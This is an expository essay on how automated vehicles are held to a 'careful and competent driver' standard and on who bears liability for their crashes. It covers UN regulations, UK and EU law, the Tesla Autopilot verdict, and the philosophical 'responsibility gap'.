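The engineering body IEEE took up the idea of a formal safety model. Its working group originally aimed to produce a rule-based mathematical model for the decisions of automated vehicles, according to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023). But the standard that IEEE published in 2022, IEEE 2846, only lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' movements that a manufacturer's safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

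According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), IEEE 2846 leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine its assumptions and does not specify how those assumptions should depend on the vehicle's operational design domain. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for checking compliance, does not prescribe how the vehicle itself should behave, and does not guarantee that two compliant vehicles will be safe together.

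Suppose one manufacturer assumes that the vehicle in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s², and also sets b to 6. At 20 m/s, its vans would follow at about 14 metres. If the vehicle in front comes from another manufacturer and can brake at 8 m/s², it will stop in eight metres less than the first manufacturer assumed. In the worst case, the van will hit it, even though both manufacturers disclosed their assumptions.

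Researchers can estimate suitable values from recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does for four kinds of situation. They can use the recordings to measure how often drivers brake harder than a given rate, but not to decide how rare an event must be before a careful driver may ignore it. Common behaviour can also be unreasonable. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, a court can still find each of them negligent.

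### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have set numerical limits for careful driving in at least one case. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the vehicle on suitable main roads until they ask the person in the driving seat to take over. It originally limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

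Some of the regulation's requirements are exact. The version reproduced by the legal database Lexploria includes a table of following distances, with a minimum gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. With the other RSS values above, that gap corresponds to b ≈ 4.4 m/s². Where the regulation has no specific requirement, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

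To give that phrase a testable meaning, the regulation describes two model drivers, which manufacturers and authorities can use as guidance in three situations. One of these is a cut-in, where a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out how the first model driver responds:

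1. It notices the cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.
4. Its braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds and stays there.

A collision counts as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s when a car travelling at 10 m/s starts to move into its lane. The gap closes by 11.5 metres before the model driver starts braking, and by about 9.5 metres more before the two speeds match. The collision is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 21 metres when the model driver noticed the other car. If the model driver reacted half a second faster, the minimum gap would be 16 metres.

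The second model driver tries to anticipate danger. It brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each human driver's evasive braking from the recording and let the model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The team concluded that the first model was not as competent and careful as it should be, the second was overcautious, and both needed substantial improvement.

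The selection of cases favours the human drivers, because in a near-crash the driver, by definition, avoided crashing. Equally careful drivers may have crashed in similar situations. However, only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes, so the selection probably explains little of the difference. The study is also limited to cut-ins in which the driver braked and did not steer.

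Doubt also comes from the models' inputs. Before running the models, analysts reduce real traffic to a few numbers, such as the speeds and the initial gap. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) finds that the way they do this affects the models' simulated performance, by an amount that depends on the situation, the driver model and the test criteria.

A numerical test can also limit how safe manufacturers try to make their cars. In the example above, a collision from a gap of 20 metres counts as unpreventable, so the test gives manufacturers no reason to prevent it, even if a car with faster reactions could. The regulation acknowledges that automated systems can prevent some, but not all, of the collisions that a competent driver cannot.

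The United Nations has since adopted a broader regulation, UN Regulation 185, from June 2026. It covers automated driving systems in general and requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reports. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats that driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may apply it using reference drivers or other approaches, but must explain their choice.

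This avoids writing a flawed model into law, but it lets manufacturers choose a comparison that favours them. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) had already noted that a comparison with a careful driver could rest on accident statistics, rule violations or changes in traffic flow. A van might do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

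### The British standard

In Britain, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* builds on it. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel without anyone monitoring it, both safely (to an acceptably safe standard) and legally (with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction). The assessment depends on where and in what circumstances the vehicle will drive itself.

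The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves the detailed meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must prepare. Under section 2, the principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first statement.

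The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that adding to the international requirements would delay the safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. Others pointed out that it is already higher than the average driver meets.

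The draft contains ten principles, none of which includes a number. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably, interact safely with emergency services, and operate only within their design limits. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets in Britain will be too small to provide statistically significant evidence, local police data are not always reliable, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

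That expectation is plausible for people, since an examiner who sees a learner give way to one cyclist can assume the learner would recognise another in different clothes. A neural network might not recognise the second cyclist, so the authorities will also need evidence about its perception.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The trade association techUK supports using behaviour instead of numerical targets, but wants further guidance and flexible application. Clinch and Chamberlayne write in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that their law firm objects to soft wording. They argue that a duty to "seek to minimise" risk is weaker than a duty to take active steps to minimise it, and "be considerate around" pedestrians seems to them weaker than the careful and competent standard itself.

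The department is analysing the responses. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027, and the government aims to have the whole regime running in the second half of that year. Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots under older laws. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports that these pilots must already be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

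### The computer driver

British officials will apply their standard mainly before a vehicle is on the road, and then to the fleet each year. In the United States, Widen and Koopman want courts to apply a similar standard to each crash. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A court could then find that the computer had driven negligently, just as it could with a person, and the manufacturer would be legally responsible.

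The standard is the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that this is a reasonable driver, not an average one. An injured pedestrian would need to show that the van drove carelessly and that this caused the injury, but would not need to find the flaw in its design or training.

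In the Cruise crash, for example, a court could ask whether an attentive driver who had just hit a pedestrian would have driven off without finding out where she was. The court would not have to examine how the software classified the collision.

The proposal also fits the American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment while the states regulate drivers. If the law treated a computer driver only as equipment, responsibility for driving standards would shift to the federal government.

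A fleet's good safety statistics would not excuse careless driving in a particular case. Koopman and Widen's *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) argues that fleet averages give weak support for decisions about early deployment and can hide a shift of risk onto vulnerable people. If the parcel company's vans prevented ten collisions and caused one that a reasonable driver would have avoided, the manufacturer would still be liable for that one, just as a human driver with a long accident-free record is liable for a careless crash.

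Handing control of a vehicle back to a person raises a different problem. Someone who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the traffic, and the manufacturer could blame them for a crash they had no fair chance to prevent. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2023) propose a period after the take-over request during which the law could not treat the person as contributorily negligent (partly to blame through their own carelessness). If that period were ten seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s would cover 300 metres before the person could share the blame. This would give the manufacturer good reason to make the car keep driving safely, or stop safely, throughout the handover.

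A fixed period of ten seconds is easy for engineers to design for, but it may be more than enough on an empty motorway and too little at a confusing junction. Where a person supervises the computer continuously, Koopman prefers more flexible rules, under which the vehicle must monitor the driver's attention effectively and the driver must intervene when a reasonable person would know to do so.

### Precise rules or open standards?

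A minimum gap of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h is a rule, because it specifies what is required before anyone drives. Reasonable care is a standard, and a court decides what it required only after the event. Engineers can build a rule into a safety filter, prove that the filter enforces it and show a regulator the proof, but they cannot do this with a standard until somebody turns it into numbers.

Predictability also matters to the public, because other drivers can learn what to expect from vehicles that all follow the same rule. If each manufacturer interprets reasonable care separately, two careful designs may be incompatible, like the two vans with different braking assumptions. Juries may also disagree about whether a 22-metre gap at 20 m/s is careless, and the manufacturer would not find out how they would decide until it had sold thousands of vans.

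Rules work badly in situations that the people who wrote them did not consider. A following-distance rule, for example, does not cover a pedestrian trapped under the vehicle. An open standard such as "interacts safely with emergency services" lets an official consider a fire hose lying across the road, even if the guidance does not mention hoses. This helps people judge the software's behaviour afterwards, but it doesn't specify what the software should do at the time, when it has no official or jury to consult.

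Some driving is lawful but dangerous. A van might pass a school at exactly the speed limit while children are running out of the gate, when a careful driver would slow down. RSS covers some of these cases through its rule about limited visibility, but only if the engineers' assumptions allow for a child who runs. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* treats safety and legality as separate tests, so a record free of traffic offences is not enough.

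A vehicle sometimes has to break a traffic rule, as when a van must cross a solid line to let an ambulance through. The Act leaves some room for this because it requires only an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions. The draft principles, however, require vehicles both to follow traffic law and to interact safely with emergency services, but do not rank these requirements.

Comparing the van with a human driver also has limits. If b is 6 m/s², a van that responds in half a second needs a gap of 22 metres at 20 m/s. A human with the 1.15-second response time of the UN model driver needs 41 metres. A van at 22 metres would look reckless by human standards, though its risk of hitting the car in front may be no higher. The driver in front cannot tell how quickly the van reacts and may feel threatened. A court might accept the shorter gap if it compared only outcomes, but might not if it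 compared conduct.

Regulation 157 combines the two approaches. It sets exact distances where its drafters could agree on them and relies on the standard of the competent and careful driver for the rest. This works only if complying with the distances is not a complete defence. Otherwise a manufacturer could let its vans follow at the minimum gap in fog and cite the table in its defence. If courts and regulators can still find such driving careless, their decisions give engineers grounds to revise b or the response time. The manufacturer can then change the setting in every van it has sold, though it must check that the longer gaps do not create new hazards, such as more drivers cutting in.

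## Liability: who pays, and what that does for safety

A court can find a van's driving careless only if an injured person sues, and few people sue unless they expect to recover money. The rules on compensation therefore matter to engineers as well as to victims. A manufacturer or parcel company that has to pay for the harm its vans cause has a financial reason to prevent it.

### How much care is enough?

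Courts usually describe negligence in words, but the American judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula. His case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand test, the law requires a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a whole fleet, P becomes the expected number of accidents that the precaution would prevent.

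Suppose better sensors for a fleet would cost $3 million and prevent 0.4 deaths on average, and a court values each death at $13 million. The sensors would avoid an expected loss of 0.4 × $13 million = $5.2 million, so a company that leaves them out is negligent. If they prevented only 0.2 deaths, the avoided loss would be $2.6 million and the law would not require them. Applying the test here therefore requires knowing the probability of harm, P, to within a factor of two, but engineers may not know the probability of a rare neural network failure to within a factor of ten.

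The rule of liability determines what the company gains by taking care. Suppose the fleet would cause one death on average without the sensors and 0.6 with them. The company's expected costs are then:

| Rule | Without the sensors | With the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No victim can claim | $0 | $3 million |
| Negligence | $5.2 million | $3 million |
| Strict liability | $13 million | $10.8 million |

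Under negligence, a company without the sensors pays for the 0.4 deaths that they would have prevented. Once it fits the sensors, it pays nothing for the other 0.6 deaths. Under strict liability, it still pays $7.8 million for those deaths, which gives it a reason to look for better sensors or drive fewer miles. If no victim can claim, fitting the sensors costs the company money and saves it nothing.

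### A pedestrian's claims in English law

A pedestrian injured by the van in England loses the vicarious liability claim against the parcel company because no employee was driving. This leaves aside, for now, the special British statute on automated vehicles.

She could instead argue that the company was careless. Employers must select, train and monitor their drivers properly, and Burton and colleagues think a court might recognise a similar duty to choose a suitable driving system and maintain, update and monitor it. But a company that follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely breach that duty, and it would be liable only for kinds of harm it could have foreseen.

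A negligence claim against the manufacturer is slow and expensive. If the van left the factory as designed, the pedestrian has to show that the design was at fault, for example because testing was inadequate, and that the manufacturer should have foreseen the risk when it sold the van. If the van became dangerous only later, and the manufacturer had no reason to expect this, her claim fails, although the manufacturer may then have a duty to recall the vans.

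The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not require her to prove fault, but it was written for physical goods and probably does not cover software unless the supplier delivers it in a physical form. An update sent over the internet may therefore fall outside it. A van that meets official safety standards is also hard to call defective. The manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed a producer to discover the defect, though courts have applied this narrowly. It has another defence if the defect arose after the sale, which is a serious obstacle to her claim when a network's weakness appears only because the streets have changed, for example when a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

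The gap is smaller for a patient treated on the AI Clinician's advice. A doctor who follows obviously bad advice is negligent, and the patient can claim against the doctor or the hospital. But the claim fails if it was reasonable to rely on the system, even if a human colleague would have been negligent to give the same advice.

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, has since expressed similar concerns. Its *Product liability* project notes that the few reported cases under the 1987 Act suggest claimants may struggle to prove defect and causation when the technology is complex.

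### Should the user pay, or the maker?

Burton and colleagues want tort law to be "tech neutral", so that it neither encourages nor discourages a technology that is exactly as dangerous to other people as what it replaces. Under their statutory form of vicarious liability, a court would treat the driving system as a person only to make its user pay. The parcel company would be liable if the van drove in a way that would have been negligent for a human driver. They reject full legal personhood because it would let the system own property and sue.

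They also argue that stronger claims against manufacturers would not be enough, because the company would still reduce its own liability by replacing its drivers. But their proposal would make the company pay for errors that only the manufacturer can correct. The company would have to recover the money through its purchase contract or choose a safer supplier next time.

The American legal scholar Ryan Abbott makes the opposite complaint in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He argues that the law discourages automation because people are liable only for carelessness, while the suppliers of machines are usually strictly liable. He compares a crane operator who carelessly drops a steel frame on a passer-by with a computer-operated crane that drops one after misidentifying the delivery point. The harm is the same, but the supplier of the computer-operated crane is liable even if it took every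 reasonable precaution.

Abbott would judge such a machine under negligence once its supplier had proved that it was probably safer, on average, than a person. The court would then examine what the machine did, much as with the proposed "computer driver", and the supplier would pay if a reasonable person would have done better. Strict liability would return if, for example, the supplier had predicted one death per 200 million miles and claimants showed that the real rate was one per 50 million.

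The two complaints are compatible because they concern different defendants. A single crash may cost the parcel company less than an employee's crash would have, and cost the manufacturer more.

Strict liability discourages a safer machine less than Abbott suggests. Suppose human drivers would cause ten injuries a year, four of them through carelessness, and machines would cause five. The drivers would pay for four injuries and the supplier, under strict liability, for all five, although the machines injure half as many people. But if the drivers had been careless in nine cases, the machines would cost less in damages. Abbott cites an official figure that 94 per cent of crashes involve human error. Not all of that error is negligence, but a machine that causes 82 per cent fewer injuries, as Waymo reports, would cost less in damages than human drivers if they were careless in more than 18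 per cent of cases. This assumes that courts award the same damages against a manufacturer as against a driver.

Proving that a machine is safer is easier in court than in a statistical test, because a civil claim need only be more likely true than not. At 50 per cent confidence, the test-length formula requires about 64 million miles without a death to show that a machine matches the human average, compared with 275 million at 95 per cent. Abbott's rule could therefore reduce a manufacturer's liability on fairly weak evidence. People injured by errors that a careful human might also have made would then receive nothing.

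### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already impose strict liability for some activities because no amount of care makes them safe. In England the doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting, which remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care and are not in common use.

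The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems in this way. The argument is much weaker for an automated delivery van. Driving is common, and a van that causes fewer injuries than human drivers do is hard to call abnormally dangerous. The doctrine might fit an experimental fleet with no safety record, but it would fit less well as the fleet built up a good one. A legislature that wanted strict liability for all automated vehicles would have to impose it by statute.

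### Making the insurer pay first

Britain did something close to this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in a public place, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but the payment may be lower if the victim was partly to blame. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

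This means that an insurance company, rather than an injured pedestrian, has to argue about neural networks. The company has lawyers, engineers and data from many accidents. But the Act applies only if the vehicle was in a mode that did not require anyone to control or monitor it.

That condition became important on 3 September 2026, when Uber and the driving-software company Wayve began offering taxi rides in London with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the solicitors Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's duty to supervise would appear to exclude the Act's strict liability, though this depends on the vehicle's mode and the driver's exact responsibilities.

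If that is right, a pedestrian hit by one of these taxis must show that the safety driver was negligent or that the vehicle was defective. A safety driver who had one second to react may not have been negligent. The pedestrian's claim could therefore be harder to prove than that of someone hit by a taxi with nobody on board, even if the same software made the same mistake.

### The new European rules

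The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) strengthens claims against manufacturers. It applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover older ones. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither law until a correction in May 2026.

The directive still requires a victim to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. It removes several of the obstacles that the pedestrian faces in England.

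Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside commercial activity. The maker of a defective driving system is therefore liable alongside the maker of the van that contains it. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This could apply to a safety filter sold as a separate component.

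A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is a neural network's test results.

A court must presume that the product was defective if

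- the defendant does not disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances.

Once the victim has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

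In the Cruise crash, for example, a court might regard driving off with a person underneath as an obvious malfunction, even though Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Under the directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the fleeing Nissan driver's fault would not lower the pedestrian's compensation. The pedestrian's own decision to cross against a red signal might lower it.

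The directive also limits the defence that a defect arose after sale. Manufacturers can no longer use it if the defect was caused by software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within their control. They have control if they are able to supply updates. So if a new kind of scooter appears and the van's network cannot recognise it, the manufacturer may be liable for not supplying a network that can recognise it.

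Manufacturers keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though countries may restrict or exclude it. The defence will be difficult to apply to neural networks. In Koopman and Widen's example, a network missed people in yellow clothing. Its developers could have discovered this by testing it on photographs of such people, which was technically easy, but nobody had thought of it. If courts ask only whether the test was possible, the defence will seldom succeed.

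The directive does not make the parcel company liable merely for using the van. It closes much of the gap in claims against the manufacturer, but it does not remove the incentive to replace drivers, which concerned Burton and colleagues.

### How countries are applying them

A directive binds governments, and a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company until the country concerned has passed its own law. All 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to do so. With less than four months left, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress.

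Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts there will be able to order suppliers and software companies to disclose evidence even if those companies are not being sued. An independent expert can examine source code or training data first, so that the opposing party does not immediately see it.

National laws will differ even though the directive aims for a single standard. Finland excludes the defence of undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose to help victims who have difficulty proving their claims, even if the difficulty is not "excessive". Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

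Northern Ireland must follow the directive too, because of its special trading arrangements with the EU. By September 2026 it had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

Some countries and politicians want liability rules specifically for AI. Under an Italian decree in force since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system can obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly against a liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate EU-wide AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

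The rest of the UK keeps the 1987 Act for now. In October 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed extending it to software and AI systems, with a final report expected in late 2027. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, a defendant would choose either to accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50 per cent of the loss, or to try to prove that the product was not defective (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, 2026).

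Legal costs aside, a manufacturer would gain by contesting a claim if it had a better than even chance of winning. This would reward companies that keep good evidence of safety. But a manufacturer that knew its van was defective could pay half, and the victim would bear the rest unless the court adjusted the figure.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on automated driving concerned a car with a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

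On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). It ordered the company to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis from the defence side, calls this the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

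Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial. After the trial, it asked the court to set aside the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the result contradicted basic Florida tort law and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026) and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla was expected to appeal.

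The verdict shows that a manufacturer cannot always avoid liability by blaming an inattentive driver. It is weaker evidence about driverless vans, because the jury could divide the blame between Tesla and a plainly careless driver. The $43 million was Tesla's third of about $130 million in compensation. Under the European directive, the victims could have claimed the full amount from Tesla if the court had found the car defective, and Tesla could then have pursued the driver for his share.

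The award could influence design decisions across the industry because of its size, but it came more than six years after the crash. A company that updates its software every four weeks would have released about 80 versions in that time.

### When the threat of a lawsuit improves safety

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability, the threat of being sued after an accident, with rules that apply before one. Liability works best when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, can pay for the harm it may cause, and expects victims to sue. Shavell also considered administrative costs, which favour liability because courts get involved only after harm has occurred.

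Manufacturers usually know more than regulators about their own vehicles. Cruise had the data from its crash while California's DMV was still relying on what the company told it. Liability lets a company use this knowledge to find the cheapest precaution, whereas a regulator might require the wrong one. But when the risk comes from rare failures of a neural network, the company may not know about the risk either.

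Strict liability gives a company more reason to investigate risks than negligence does, because under negligence the company may escape liability for risks it could not reasonably have foreseen. Regulators can also combine crash data from several companies and notice a problem that is too rare for any one company to detect.

A more serious problem is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing a faulty update that causes $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $500,000. A safety check that costs $1 million and removes the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the company only half of what it spent.

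Compulsory insurance for the full $500 million can correct this. The insurer would have to charge at least $5 million a year for the risk but could charge far less if the company carried out the check, so the check would save the company money. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the check is effective, so insurers need much the same evidence as regulators. If insurers charge every fleet the same premium, insurance compensates victims but gives an individual company little reason to improve.

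Insurers also depend on accidents being largely independent. A thousand vans with the same new software might all make the same mistake on the same morning, which a thousand human drivers are unlikely to do. An insurer could respond by limiting cover, which would leave some victims unpaid. The European directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where the liable company is insolvent. The German parliament has asked its government to study a privately financed fund.

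Shavell's last main condition is that victims sue. In the sensor example, the company saves $5.2 million in compensation only if every victim claims successfully. If victims recover less than about 58 per cent of what the law entitles them to, the sensors cost the company more than they save it.

Liability provides better incentives for preventing collisions than for preventing less visible harms. People injured by a van usually know what hit them, but a family whose relative died of sepsis may never know that a computer recommended the dose, and even the doctors may be unable to tell whether another dose would have saved the patient. Similarly, the victims of a fire cannot easily show how much worse their injuries were because a robotaxi delayed the fire engine. Regulators can sometimes detect these harms in hospital or emergency-service statistics.

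### Records and standards

After a collision, a claim may depend on data that only the company holds. Useful records include the sensor data, the software version, the network's outputs, any intervention by a safety filter, and commands from remote or onboard staff. With the exact network and its inputs, engineers can rerun it and examine how it responded to the pedestrian.

A right to disclosure has limited value if the company never recorded the data. The European presumption against a company that fails to disclose evidence covers only evidence at its disposal, so a company might benefit from keeping fewer records. The victim could still rely on the rule for cases where proof is excessively difficult, but a legal duty to record crashes would be more dependable. That duty would also protect a manufacturer whose van had driven carefully.

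Following recognised safety standards already helps a manufacturer defend a negligence claim in England, but manufacturers would like further protection. The European directive provides a defence only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead the court to presume that the product is defective.

A complete defence for complying with the standards would make liability predictable and encourage companies to adopt them. It would also stop juries from imposing requirements that the regulator had considered and rejected. Shavell objects that companies would then have no reason to do more than the rules require, although they often know of dangers that the regulator does not. This objection is especially strong for learned components, because the standards are incomplete and manufacturers help to write them.

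Burton and colleagues suggest an industry code of practice as a quicker supplement to legislation. The code could set safety requirements and promise compensation to victims, and auditors could report companies that failed to follow it. Courts might also use it to decide what reasonable care requires.

Compliance with a standard should count for more when the standard covers the danger that caused the injury. If the van's brakes failed, compliance with ISO 26262 would be relevant evidence of care. It would be much weaker evidence if the brakes worked but the network misclassified the pedestrian as a road sign, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions.

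## Who answers for harm when no one was in control

A company can compensate a victim's family without settling whether anyone deserves blame. After an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Uber quickly settled with her family. The criminal case took another five years, and people still disagree about whether the right person was convicted. Some philosophers think that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody to convict.

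### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its best-known form. A responsible person, in his account, is someone whom others can rightly ask to explain their intentions, or can rightly resent or praise. He argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they could control. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between suitable alternatives.
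2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results of using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers.
3. The programmer of a learning machine gives up part of this control. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read it from a network's weights. If the machine keeps learning in use, its surroundings also shape what it does.
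4. The operator cannot make up for this by supervising if the machine has more information than a person or acts too quickly.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

A candle illustrates the second premise. If it burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias illustrates the third with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.

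Matthias does not think society can give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concludes that society must find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. If the network in the parcel company's van stopped learning before release, engineers can test the exact version the van uses and measure how often it errs. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, a particular lift could still fail.

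### Is there really a gap?

Blame does not usually require that kind of guarantee. A drunk driver cannot predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but he knows he is taking an unreasonable risk. Similarly, a company that releases a van knowing that its network misses too many pedestrians has chosen that risk, even if it cannot predict which ones the network will miss. On this view there is no gap, because designers and deployers are responsible for the decision to use the machine. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without an adequate warning.

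This reply works well when the risk was unreasonable. Suppose instead that the company tested the van thoroughly, had good evidence that it was safer than human drivers, and monitored it after release. If the van then kills someone through an error that no sensible test would have revealed, the company has done nothing wrong. Defenders of the gap will say this is the case they had in mind, while critics will call it an ordinary accident.

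A company's responsibility can also be hard to divide among its staff. Hundreds of people may have contributed to the van's behaviour, each with a small part of the control and knowledge. The company as a whole may deserve blame even if no employee deserves much.

Another reply is that people can take responsibility for things they did not control. When a child breaks a window, the parents apologise and pay for the damage, even if they could not have prevented it. A chief executive could undertake in advance to explain any serious crash, apologise to the victims and correct the cause. This would give the victims much of what they want from a responsible person. But the promise would not make the executive guilty of the crash, and it would still be unfair to resent someone who did everything right. The company could also pay a junior employee to accept responsibility, which would protect the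 people who made the important decisions.

Society can also accept that gaps exist and tolerate some of them. In an example from Matthias that involves no machine learning, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Suppose human drivers would kill ten people a year on the company's routes and its vans would kill two. Refusing to use the vans because nobody would be to blame for those two deaths would lead to eight more deaths a year.

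That argument is strong if the victims' families receive compensation and somebody has to investigate and correct the fault. It is much weaker if the company could have known more and chose not to look. A company that benefits whenever nobody is to blame has a reason to stay ignorant, so people who tolerate a gap in responsibility need evidence that it was unavoidable.

### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along a lit, dry road at about 44 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

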